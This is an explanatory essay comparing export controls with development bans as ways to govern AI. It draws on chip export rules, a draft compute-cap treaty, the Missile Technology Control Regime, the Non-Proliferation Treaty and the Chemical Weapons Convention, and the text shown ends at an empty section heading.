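# Limits of controlling AI through transfer restrictions instead of development bans

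## Two ways to control a dangerous technology

The two main ways governments can control a dangerous technology are to restrict who receives it and to forbid people to make it. Export controls on nuclear and missile goods restrict who receives them, while the international treaty banning chemical weapons forbids its members to make or keep them.

Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same choice. The United States restricts sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, the processors that companies use to build and run AI models, though the details have changed often. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* in January 2026. Under this rule, applications to ship chips above a set performance level to Chinese firms face a presumption of denial, which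 means officials refuse the licence unless there is a special reason to approve it.

A ban on building powerful AI exists only in drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one such draft, written as a treaty. It would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), whatever chips they used and wherever they got them. An American company that trained such a model at home, for its own use, would break the treaty but not the export rule.

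The American rule is a transfer restriction, which limits who may receive goods, services or know-how but leaves the supplier free to make and keep them. The draft treaty is a prohibition, which bars those bound by it from developing, making or holding something, no matter who supplies it.

### Chips, training compute and weights

A current AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its model weights, which a program uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start out more or less random. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text or other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's outputs. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the training compute. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Scher and colleagues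 give about 4×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have been over their limit.

An ordinary processor could do this arithmetic, but far too slowly. AI chips are faster because they do many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and analysts often measure a computing cluster in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match it. At full speed, sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, while ten thousand would need about 28 hours. Real training takes longer because chips rarely reach their top speed, but the larger cluster would still finish far sooner.

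This arithmetic also explains why the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 H100e outside inspected sites. Together, these cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that many, and a group that tried to train a forbidden model on so little hardware would need a very long time.

Once a model is trained, anyone who has its weights and enough chips can run it. The weights are stored as a computer file. A trillion weights, at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable disk, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The US government wrote an export control for certain weights in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

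Chips are much easier to regulate than algorithms. They are physical objects that someone has to manufacture, ship and power, and officials can count them. Few companies can make advanced chips, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, which makes a serious project hard to hide. Scher and colleagues base their case for verification on these facts. An idea for a better training algorithm, by contrast, can spread through a published paper or an engineer who changes jobs.

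That is why both kinds of rule focus on chips. Under export controls, officials withhold them, while the draft treaty uses them mainly as evidence, since inspectors who know where the chips are and what they are doing can tell who is training which AI systems.

### Four differences

A transfer restriction binds the supplier and, in American practice, later owners who resell or move the goods. The intended recipient does not have to agree, and I think this is most of the method's appeal. Washington can block chip sales to Chinese firms without a treaty or Beijing's consent.

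A prohibition applies to whoever would build the technology, so it requires the builder's own government to pass a law or sign a treaty. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, unveiled by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would prohibit any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. For the rest of the world, Sanders and Casar look to international agreements, allied coordination and export controls.

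Export controls and prohibitions also define what they cover in different ways. Export officials work from a control list, the written list of goods, software and know-how that need a licence. The list sorts chips by measurable properties such as total processing performance (TPP), a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. A prohibition covers an activity or a finished product, which its drafters must define. The chemical weapons ban uses a general purpose criterion, which covers any toxic chemical intended for a forbidden use. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer may not know whether a system has either ability until it exists.

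Drafters can avoid this by banning something they can measure in advance. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) had already proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing, and Scher and colleagues take the same approach. However, the limit is a guess. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, so they set the limit low.

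Someone breaches a transfer restriction by transferring goods, or changing their use, without the required licence. What the recipient builds matters only if the licence or another rule covers it. Under a prohibition, building the technology is itself the breach. The draft treaty goes further by presuming that any unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a laboratory's intent.

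Transfer restrictions look easiest to verify, at least until the sale, because the supplier's government can check compliance at home, through its own companies and courts. For example, the January rule let exporters of somewhat weaker chips apply for case-by-case review, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tested samples from each shipment. This advantage disappears after delivery, since American officials cannot enter a Chinese data centre without China's permission. A development ban needs that kind of access from the start. Scher and colleagues propose continuing physical access to chips for inspectors, along with interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and ordinary espionage.

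### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a mixed case

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the best-known agreement on a dangerous technology, contains both kinds of rule. It opened for signature in 1968 and divides its members into "nuclear-weapon states", which had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and all others. The nuclear-weapon states are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

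Under Article I, these five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. They may keep their own and make more. Article VI obliges them, like all members, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but sets no deadline. The treaty therefore works as a transfer restriction for the five. Article II prohibits every other member from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III obliges those members to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

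Under Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, no member may provide nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material comes under IAEA checks. The treaty's ban on making bombs therefore relies on a trade restriction, and groups of supplier states later drew up detailed lists of the items it covers. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

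Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on the NPT but dropped the exemption, so the United States and China would face the same limit on training as everyone else. However, those two countries alone would make up the first Executive Council, and each would hold a veto over the technical body that runs the system. States outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips. An NPT-style exemption for the countries already ahead would probably make an AI treaty easier for them to sign, but it would also let the most advanced laboratories carry on, which defeats the purpose if the danger lies in what they are building.

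### Keeping a lead and reducing danger

Arguments about AI controls often conflate the goal of staying ahead of a rival with the goal of reducing the danger from AI itself, whoever builds it. That danger includes misuse by criminals or terrorists and the loss of human control over very capable systems.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes both approaches, voiced in the same week. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we're leading now over China by a lot" and that the United States would keep it that way. Presenting his bill the next day, Sanders argued that it is irresponsible to let the industry build more advanced products if its leaders admit they are losing control. Trump is worried about who gets there first, but an American win would not reassure Sanders.

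American chip rules mostly serve the first aim. The January rule cites the need to maintain the country's "technological superiority". To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter had to certify that its sales would not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau would total no more than half of those to customers in the United States. Such conditions make sense if the goal is to have more computing power than China, but they don't limit how much AI the world builds or address how buyers will test their models for safety. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a November press release on closing off rented access to chips, likewise commits the government to promoting American technology around the world.

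The aims do overlap. Keeping chips from a reckless government or a terrorist group reduces danger directly. Restrictions may also reduce it indirectly by preserving a country's lead, which gives it time to slow down and test its systems. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the leader uses the time that way. The lead may also be small. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

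Either a transfer restriction or a prohibition can be used for safety or to protect a lead. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026, includes a transfer restriction meant for safety. It would stop the building of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passed safety and labour laws, and it would bar exports of AI computing hardware to any country without comparable laws, including allies. The U.S. government's January 2025 chip rule, most of which it has since withdrawn, fell somewhere between promoting safety and protecting a lead. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the rule's purpose as keeping advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. A prohibition can protect a lead, as the NPT does for its five nuclear-weapon states.

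Whether a control counts as a success depends on the aim of the person judging it. If export controls held China two years behind, that would be a success for someone who wanted an American lead, but someone worried about AI itself would still have to ask what American companies did in those two years.

### Where transfer restrictions weaken

Transfer restrictions can fail to achieve even their own goals in three ways. First, smuggling, front companies or rented computers abroad can provide access that the rules were meant to prevent, which is called leakage. Second, a country can replace restricted imports with goods or methods it develops at home, which is called domestic substitution. Third, control lists go out of date because products change faster than officials rewrite the rules.

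## How supplier groups work, and what the missile regime achieved

A government that blocks exports of a dangerous technology achieves little if the buyer can get it elsewhere, and its own companies lose the sale. Producing states have therefore formed supplier regimes, groups whose members apply the same export rules to the same goods.

Seven industrial countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Supplier regimes for nuclear and chemical goods work alongside treaties that ban the weapons, at least for most countries. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022) points out that no such treaty exists for missiles. The MTCR is therefore close to a test of what transfer restrictions can achieve without a ban.

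### From an order to a refusal

Members of a regime first agree on a control list. The March 2024 edition of the missile regime's list, MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), runs to 82 pages. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, their major parts, such as engines and guidance systems, and the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive goods, such as propellants, navigation instruments and test equipment, many of which have civilian uses.

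Members also agree on guidelines for judging orders. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" for everything in Category I, whatever the buyer's purpose, and rule out sales of Category I factories. Officials consider Category II goods case by case, weighing factors such as the buyer's missile and space programmes and the risk that terrorists will obtain the goods.

Each government applies the guidelines through its own licensing system. If a Swedish company received an order for a rocket guidance system, it would apply to the Swedish authorities, who would normally refuse. On rare occasions they could approve the sale, if the buyer's government gave binding assurances about how it would use the system and Sweden took responsibility for making sure those assurances were kept. Since 2003, members have also had to control unlisted goods if officials warn the exporter that the goods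 may be meant for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This "catch-all" rule works much like the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons ban.

If Sweden refused a sale, it would notify the other members. If the buyer then approached an Italian company, Italy would have to consult Sweden before approving the same sale. This "no-undercut" rule is meant to keep a member that refuses a sale from losing it to another member. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, by Tom Karako of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the rule as a promise to refuse whatever another member has refused. According to the MTCR's own account, members only have to consult.

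The rule also depends on prompt notices, which members have often been slow to send. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, the US Congress's audit office found in 2002 that 65 percent of members did not report refusals on time. The regime has no inspectors and no penalties for members that ignore its guidelines.

Members make all decisions by consensus, so any one of the 35 can block a new member or a change to the control list, called the annex. Italy held up India's application because India had arrested two Italian servicemen (Alberque and Wright, 2021, *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*). India joined in 2016. Russia and Ukraine are both members, and Russia held the chair until October 2022, eight months into its full-scale invasion. The March 2024 annex marks changes to only one entry.

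### The main supplier regimes

The MTCR is one of five main supplier regimes that governments have set up since the Second World War.

| Regime | Began | What prompted it | What members control | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949–50 | The start of the Cold War | Arms, nuclear goods and advanced industrial goods bound for communist countries | 17 when it closed in 1994 |
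| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied | Nuclear material, reactors, and equipment for making bomb fuel | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran | Chemicals, germs and equipment useful for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the European Union |
| MTCR | 1987 | The spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons | Rockets, drones, their parts and the means of making them | 35 |
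| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of CoCom | Conventional arms, and civilian goods with military uses, including electronics | 42 |

CoCom's members wanted to keep the Soviet bloc behind in military technology, and each could veto another's exports of listed goods. The other four groups target weapons rather than particular countries, and give no member a veto over another's sales. Like CoCom, American chip controls target a rival, but no group with that kind of veto backs them. Wassenaar, CoCom's nearest successor, includes Russia, and its members have lately struggled to agree on updates.

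In September 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from one of its main rules. Since 1992 its members had agreed to sell reactors and fuel to states outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if the buyer accepted international inspection of all its nuclear facilities. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has nuclear weapons and keeps its military facilities closed to inspectors. Supporters argued that the exemption would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, while critics objected that it rewarded the country whose nuclear test had led to the group's creation.

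### Why 500 kilograms and 300 kilometres

Missiles vary continuously in size, so the MTCR's founders had to decide where the strictest rules would begin. Karako quotes a history of the talks by Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators. In June 1983 a Pentagon working group asked a nuclear weapons laboratory how light a new nuclear state could make a bomb. A staff member there estimated 450 to 1,000 kilograms, and the group chose 500. For the range, the group looked at Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to spread. A country that kept its launchers well back from the border and wanted to hit targets well beyond it would need a range of about 300 kilometres.

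Alberque and Wright trace the range instead to the performance of the Soviet Scud missile. Both explanations may be true, since the Scud was the missile that most worried the founders.

The missile regime's founders could base their threshold on a physical quantity, the weight of a crude nuclear bomb, but the proposed limit on AI training has no similar basis.

The missile regime's 500-kilogram payload threshold soon proved too high. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had designed missile warheads for chemical and biological weapons, which can weigh far less than that. In response, members extended the presumption of denial in 1992 and 1993 to missiles of any size that they judged the buyer intended for such weapons. They also began to require licences for all missiles with a range of at least 300 kilometres, whatever their payload, but left the Category I thresholds unchanged.

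### Who deserves credit for the abandoned missiles

Spector (2018) argues in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* that the regime has been remarkably effective at limiting the spread of missiles. In 1990, Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint project to build the Condor II ballistic missile, and Taiwan gave up a satellite launcher that could have doubled as a missile. Brazil stopped two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and South Africa abandoned its missile and its closely related space rocket in 1994.

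Diplomacy contributed to these results alongside the refusal to sell parts. Diplomats could ask countries to give up missiles that met a shared definition of dangerous, and could offer membership in return. The United States often supported an applicant only if it scrapped its Category I missiles. According to Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, written for the regime's 25th anniversary, Brazil joined in 1995 after winning American technical help for its space launches. Karp estimates that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and that by 2012 only Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan still were.

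Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu, who had advised two UN expert panels on missiles, interprets the same cases differently in Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, written for the regime's twentieth anniversary. Sidhu thinks Argentina, Brazil and South Africa owed their decisions at least as much to changes in domestic politics and calmer relations with their neighbours. Egypt had peace with Israel and about $2 billion a year in American aid to protect. Iraq left the Condor project to build its own missiles, and it took a war and years of UN inspections to stop that programme. Taiwan went on to develop cruise missiles, which fly like small aircraft.

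Spector concedes much of this, including the importance of new leaders, improved security and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He claims only that the regime let diplomats exploit the openings these changes created. That is plausible, but it makes the regime one of several causes, and its contribution could have been anything from small to decisive.

The two largely agree on the failures. India, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all expanded their missile forces from outside the regime, and Sidhu writes that even its strongest supporters admit it did not slow them much. Companies in member countries provided some of the help. A list of suppliers that Iraq gave the UN Security Council in 2002 named nine American companies, seven British and one French.

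Sidhu adds that the embargo may have helped some of these programmes at home. India officially justified its missile programme partly as a way to become less vulnerable to technology embargoes. Sidhu also points to missile tests after the regime began in April 1987, including Israeli tests from that year and Indian tests from 1988. The tests are weak evidence, because missiles that flew so soon after the regime began must already have been in development. India's justification is better evidence of a motive, although governments also give such reasons for projects they would pursue anyway.

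### What a delay is worth

In *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry (2003) concludes that the regime can temporarily weaken a state's determination to build ballistic missiles but cannot prevent it from eventually doing so. Alberque and Wright largely agree. They think a state willing to bear the cost will probably succeed, and that export controls mainly make the effort slower and more expensive.

Iran shows how hard it is to estimate how much export controls delay a missile program. Karp cites American diplomatic cables alleging that Chinese-made graphite vanes, which steer a rocket by deflecting its exhaust, were still reaching Iran through North Korea in 2010. This suggests Iran still needed imports, so tighter controls might have hurt its program. Uzi Rubin, an Israeli missile expert whom Karp also cites, believed that Iran's own industry had advanced too far for export controls to stop the program,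 and that imports mostly sped it up.

A delay is most useful if something else changes in the meantime. Argentina's politics changed before its missile was ready, while North Korea's did not. Pressure on buyers can also reduce the number of customers while export controls limit supply. Pollack (2011), in *Missile control*, judges that this pressure worked better than the controls. Egypt, Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen appear to have quietly stopped buying North Korean missiles, and American pressure probably played a part. Pressure did not work on Iran or Syria, which moved from buying North Korean missiles to developing new ones with Pyongyang.

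Cruise missiles, by contrast, have spread widely, and Karp describes the controls on them as weakening. Alberque and Wright count three countries with them in 1987, and 23 countries and one armed group in 2021. The technology became simpler, and leading members of the regime made the weapons respectable by using them.

### The American exception for drones

The missile regime has always exempted aircraft with a pilot on board, including fighter jets that can carry a nuclear bomb much further than 300 kilometres. But a large drone with the same payload and range falls into Category I, alongside ballistic missiles.

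The United States first tried to get the regime's members to loosen its rules on drones. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) traces the attempt from a 2017 white paper to a March 2018 proposal to move slower drones into Category II. Other members did not agree, and in July 2020 the Trump administration began on its own to treat some large drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. The Biden administration kept the change.

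On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of fighter aircraft. The text of the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines did not change, but exports of large American drones no longer face a presumption of denial. Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, quotes an American official who wanted the country to be "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China." Reuters (2025) reported that the first large beneficiary was likely to be Saudi Arabia, which had asked for more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones.

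The loosening continued in 2026. A Commerce Department rule of 14 August raised the flight time at which commercial drones face national security restrictions from 30 minutes to three hours, but tightened exports to countries under sanctions, according to CPM Defence Network's *Die USA wollen die Drohnen-Exporte stärken* (2026). A White House defence-industry strategy published that month left open further easing of controls on missile technology, according to *США намерены упростить экспортный контроль за вооружениями* (2026) by the Russian state agency RIA Novosti. On 20 August, a new space policy gave the State and Commerce departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update export controls on launch technology in favour of allies, according to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*.

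Karako argues that the old American drone policy was self-defeating, because refusals to sell encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone industries and left room for China, which sells without Washington's conditions on use. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022. It is hard to know how much of these industries' growth the refusals caused, since armies wanted drones anyway. But the regime did work best while its members had most of the world's advanced technology. Once outsiders sell something comparable, a member that refuses loses the sale and may not keep the weapon from the buyer.

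The case against loosening is about precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could make it easier to justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles. Karako openly wants that outcome for close allies. The consensus rule kept the regime's text unchanged in this dispute, but it could not stop one powerful member from reinterpreting it.

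### Does nuclear help lead to nuclear weapons?

The missile cases are too few and too complicated for statistical analysis. Political scientists have instead tried to measure how supply affects the spread of nuclear weapons, by comparing countries that received foreign help with those that did not.

In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig studied the effects of what he called sensitive assistance between 1951 and 2000. He used the term for help with designing a bomb, a supply of weapons-grade material, or help with building plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Countries that received it were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, even after he accounted for industrial capacity and security threats. Ordinary civilian nuclear help made no clear difference. This supports a narrow control list focused on the hardest steps in making a bomb.

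Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000, covering areas such as reactors, fuel and training. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects train scientists and make a bomb look cheaper, which tempts leaders to build one if they later come under threat.

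Nicholas Miller found in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or obtain the bomb. Such programmes add skills, but they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

All these studies have few cases to work with. Only seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1951 and 2000: Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa and Pakistan. China had Soviet help, Israel had French help and Pakistan had Chinese help, so a statistical link between sensitive assistance and acquiring the bomb depends on a handful of countries. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan raised related concerns about such research in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (2009), including disagreement over when a weapons programme begins.

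Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that has already decided to build a bomb will look for help with enrichment, so the help may be partly a result of that decision. Kroenig's own research found that states tend to give sensitive help to countries that threaten a shared enemy, and those countries may have unusually strong reasons to want the bomb. R. Scott Kemp's later study of countries that built enrichment centrifuges largely on their own is another reason not to treat foreign help as essential. On balance, the studies make it likely that help with the hardest steps speeds up a country that wants a bomb, but they are much weaker evidence that withholding help would stop it.

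### Why success is hard to measure

It is difficult to measure what a supplier regime achieved because we can't observe the same years without it. This is especially difficult for the MTCR's first decade, from 1987 to 1997, when the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union collapsed and several countries that had been building missiles changed governments or made peace with their neighbours. Even a regime that did nothing would have looked fairly successful in those years.

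A missile that is never built because a government refused to sell the parts leaves little trace, whereas a North Korean launch makes the news everywhere. Much of the direct evidence is also secret. Members notify each other of refusals, but the regime keeps its meetings and information strictly confidential, as Brockmann and colleagues note. Researchers outside government therefore cannot count the refusals or follow what the buyers did next.

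A regime can also look worse over time, because countries that were easy to persuade stop being a concern and observers then judge it by those that remain. Karp thinks this has happened to the MTCR, which people once assessed by how many programmes it stopped and now assess by Iran and North Korea. The argument has some merit, but it can also be used to excuse a regime's failures. If a regime stops only the countries that cared least about having missiles, its record is little evidence of how it would fare against a determined one.

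Researchers could better estimate the regime's effect by comparing how long similar programmes took with and without imported parts, or by tracing what happened to a project after a particular export refusal. Both methods would require records that governments rarely release, and neither would show what a leader would have decided without the regime.

### The members' own missiles

The MTCR limits what its members sell but leaves them free to build as many missiles as they like. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have kept large arsenals, and the United States has supplied Britain with Polaris and Trident missiles for its nuclear submarines. The guidelines formally treat sales to members and outsiders alike, but critics say that in practice the regime is a club that divides the world into countries that may have missiles and countries that may not, and some call it a cartel. Sidhu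 argues that this made the regime unattractive even to countries that agreed with its principles.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty attracts a similar complaint, but it at least obliges the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. The missile regime includes no equivalent promise. A 2004 Security Council resolution softened the criticism for a while by requiring every country to control exports of this kind, which made the controls look less like a rich countries' project. The complaint has since returned, and China has sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution against the effect of export controls on peaceful technology.

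China is also the most important supplier outside the regime. It promised in 1992 to follow the original guidelines but did not accept the tighter version of 1993. In 2002 it published a control list close to the regime's own, and in 2004 the United States vetoed its membership, partly because of earlier Chinese missile sales to Pakistan. Admitting China might have weakened the rules further, as critics say Russia's entry in 1995 did, but exclusion left China with no say in rules it was supposed to follow.

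Several governments have looked for a rule that would cover possession as well. The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002, which 134 countries had signed by 2012, asks for restraint in developing and deploying ballistic missiles but does not ban owning them. In 2021 Russia called for talks on a binding global missile treaty, but the other members showed little enthusiasm. In 1987, the year the MTCR began, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their own ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, under a treaty that lasted until 2019.

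## How prohibitions work, and when they have held

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) goes further than the missile regime because it forbids its members to own the weapons as well as to sell them. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. By the end of 2024 it had 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out its inspections. No other ban on a whole class of weapons has such detailed rules for checking compliance, so the CWC is the best case for studying how a prohibition works in practice.

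### What members give up

Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. It must also declare and destroy any chemical weapons and weapons factories it has. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the convention has no exemption for great powers. The United States and Russia, which owned most of the world's chemical weapons, took on the same duties as small states such as Albania. Each member must pass criminal laws that apply the ban to people and companies on its territory.

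The drafters had trouble defining a chemical weapon because many poisons have ordinary uses. Water companies disinfect with chlorine, and plastics makers need phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War. A long list of forbidden poisons would have crippled the chemical industry, and a short one would have missed most of the danger. Either would also have missed any poison that chemists had yet to invent.

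Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, as published by the OPCW, defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule is called the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. *What is a chemical weapon?*, an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, describes prohibition as the treaty's default condition, so a government that holds a toxic chemical needs a legitimate reason for it.

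Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical is legal depends on its purpose and quantity. A laboratory that tests gas masks may hold a few grams of the nerve agent sarin, but several tonnes would be illegal whatever the owner claimed. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but an army may not use it against enemy soldiers in a trench.

The weakness of this definition is that an inspector can measure how much chlorine a plant holds but not what its owner plans to do with it. The rule on quantities helps if a government stores far more of a chemical than its industry could use, but it does little to stop an air force from taking a few cylinders from a water company's ordinary supply.

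### Schedules, inspections and trade

The Chemical Weapons Convention does use lists for routine checks. Its annex sorts certain chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar, two OPCW staff members, point out in their guide *Chemical Weapons Convention* that the schedules are there for verification and do not define a chemical weapon.

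| Group | Civilian use | Examples | Sales to non-members | OPCW inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Little or none | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Forbidden | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Some, but not in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol (textile dyeing), DMMP (flame retardant) | Forbidden since April 2000 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Often large-scale | Phosgene (plastics), triethanolamine (cosmetics, cement) | Allowed with a certificate from the buyer's government | 10 |
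| Other organic chemicals | Very wide | Most products of a modern chemical plant | No special limit | 137 |

Checking begins with annual declarations, in which members list the plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts, along with their imports and exports. The OPCW compares the exporting country's figures with the importing country's and writes to both countries if the figures disagree. They often do, usually for mundane reasons. Rautenbach and Kumar mention clerical errors, different definitions of an import, and cargo that leaves port in one year and arrives in the next.

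Inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. They give 48 hours' notice at a Schedule 2 plant and five days at a Schedule 3 plant, compare the equipment and records with the declaration, and may take samples. The OPCW (2025) counted 200 of these industry inspections in 2024, enough to cover only a small share of the several thousand plants that qualify. China has let foreign inspectors into its factories under a treaty that binds the United States equally, and the 500th industry inspection there took place in 2024, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

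Routine inspectors go only to declared plants, and a government that is cheating would probably work somewhere else, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also provides for challenge inspections. Any member can demand that the OPCW inspect any site in another member's territory, including a military base. The accused government may not refuse, but it can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate how much the inspectors see. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

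No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 27 years. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called the idea "uncharted territory". The accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, could look foolish if the accused had time to remove the evidence, and could face a retaliatory demand to inspect its own bases. The threat of a challenge may have discouraged some cheating, but the lack of requests doesn't show whether it did.

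The convention also restricts transfers. Members may supply Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and only for research, medicine or protection. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before a shipment, and no country may hold more than one tonne of these chemicals in total. Many members also apply the Australia Group's longer export lists.

These trade limits keep ingredients from countries outside the treaty and give those countries a commercial reason to join. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the American chemical industry's trade association lobbied for it and warned that companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the country stayed out. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade rules with promoting membership. They work for the organisation that runs the system, but only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside in 2023,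 which is consistent with their view.

### Novichok and other unlisted poisons

Soviet chemists developed a family of nerve agents called Novichok in the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, revealed it in the early 1990s. Governments still left the agents off the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, apparently in part because listing them would have meant publishing their structures.

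In March 2018, attackers used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter Yulia. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained the agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not include any Novichok agent at the time. The attack still broke the treaty, because Article II counts a toxic chemical intended for killing people as a chemical weapon whether or not it appears on a schedule.

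Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first change to the schedules since the convention took effect. From June 2020, governments had to declare any they held and observe the trade limits. The poisoning was illegal even before the change.

The list soon fell behind again. In August 2020 Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill on a flight in Siberia. The OPCW found in his samples a nerve agent that resembled the newly listed ones but was not on the schedules. He recovered but died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. Russia rejected the accusation.

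Epibatidine is not on the schedules either, although the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) describes it as more toxic than VX, a nerve agent in Schedule 1. The Director-General, Fernando Arias, told the five governments that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

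Under an ordinary control list, exporting an unlisted poison is a violation only if the rules also have a catch-all clause. The general purpose criterion covers unlisted poisons, so it needs no update when chemists invent a new one. But a broad definition doesn't help inspectors find a poison. In each of these cases, investigators learned of the agent because someone fell ill or died, not through routine inspections.

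### Destroyed stockpiles and continued use

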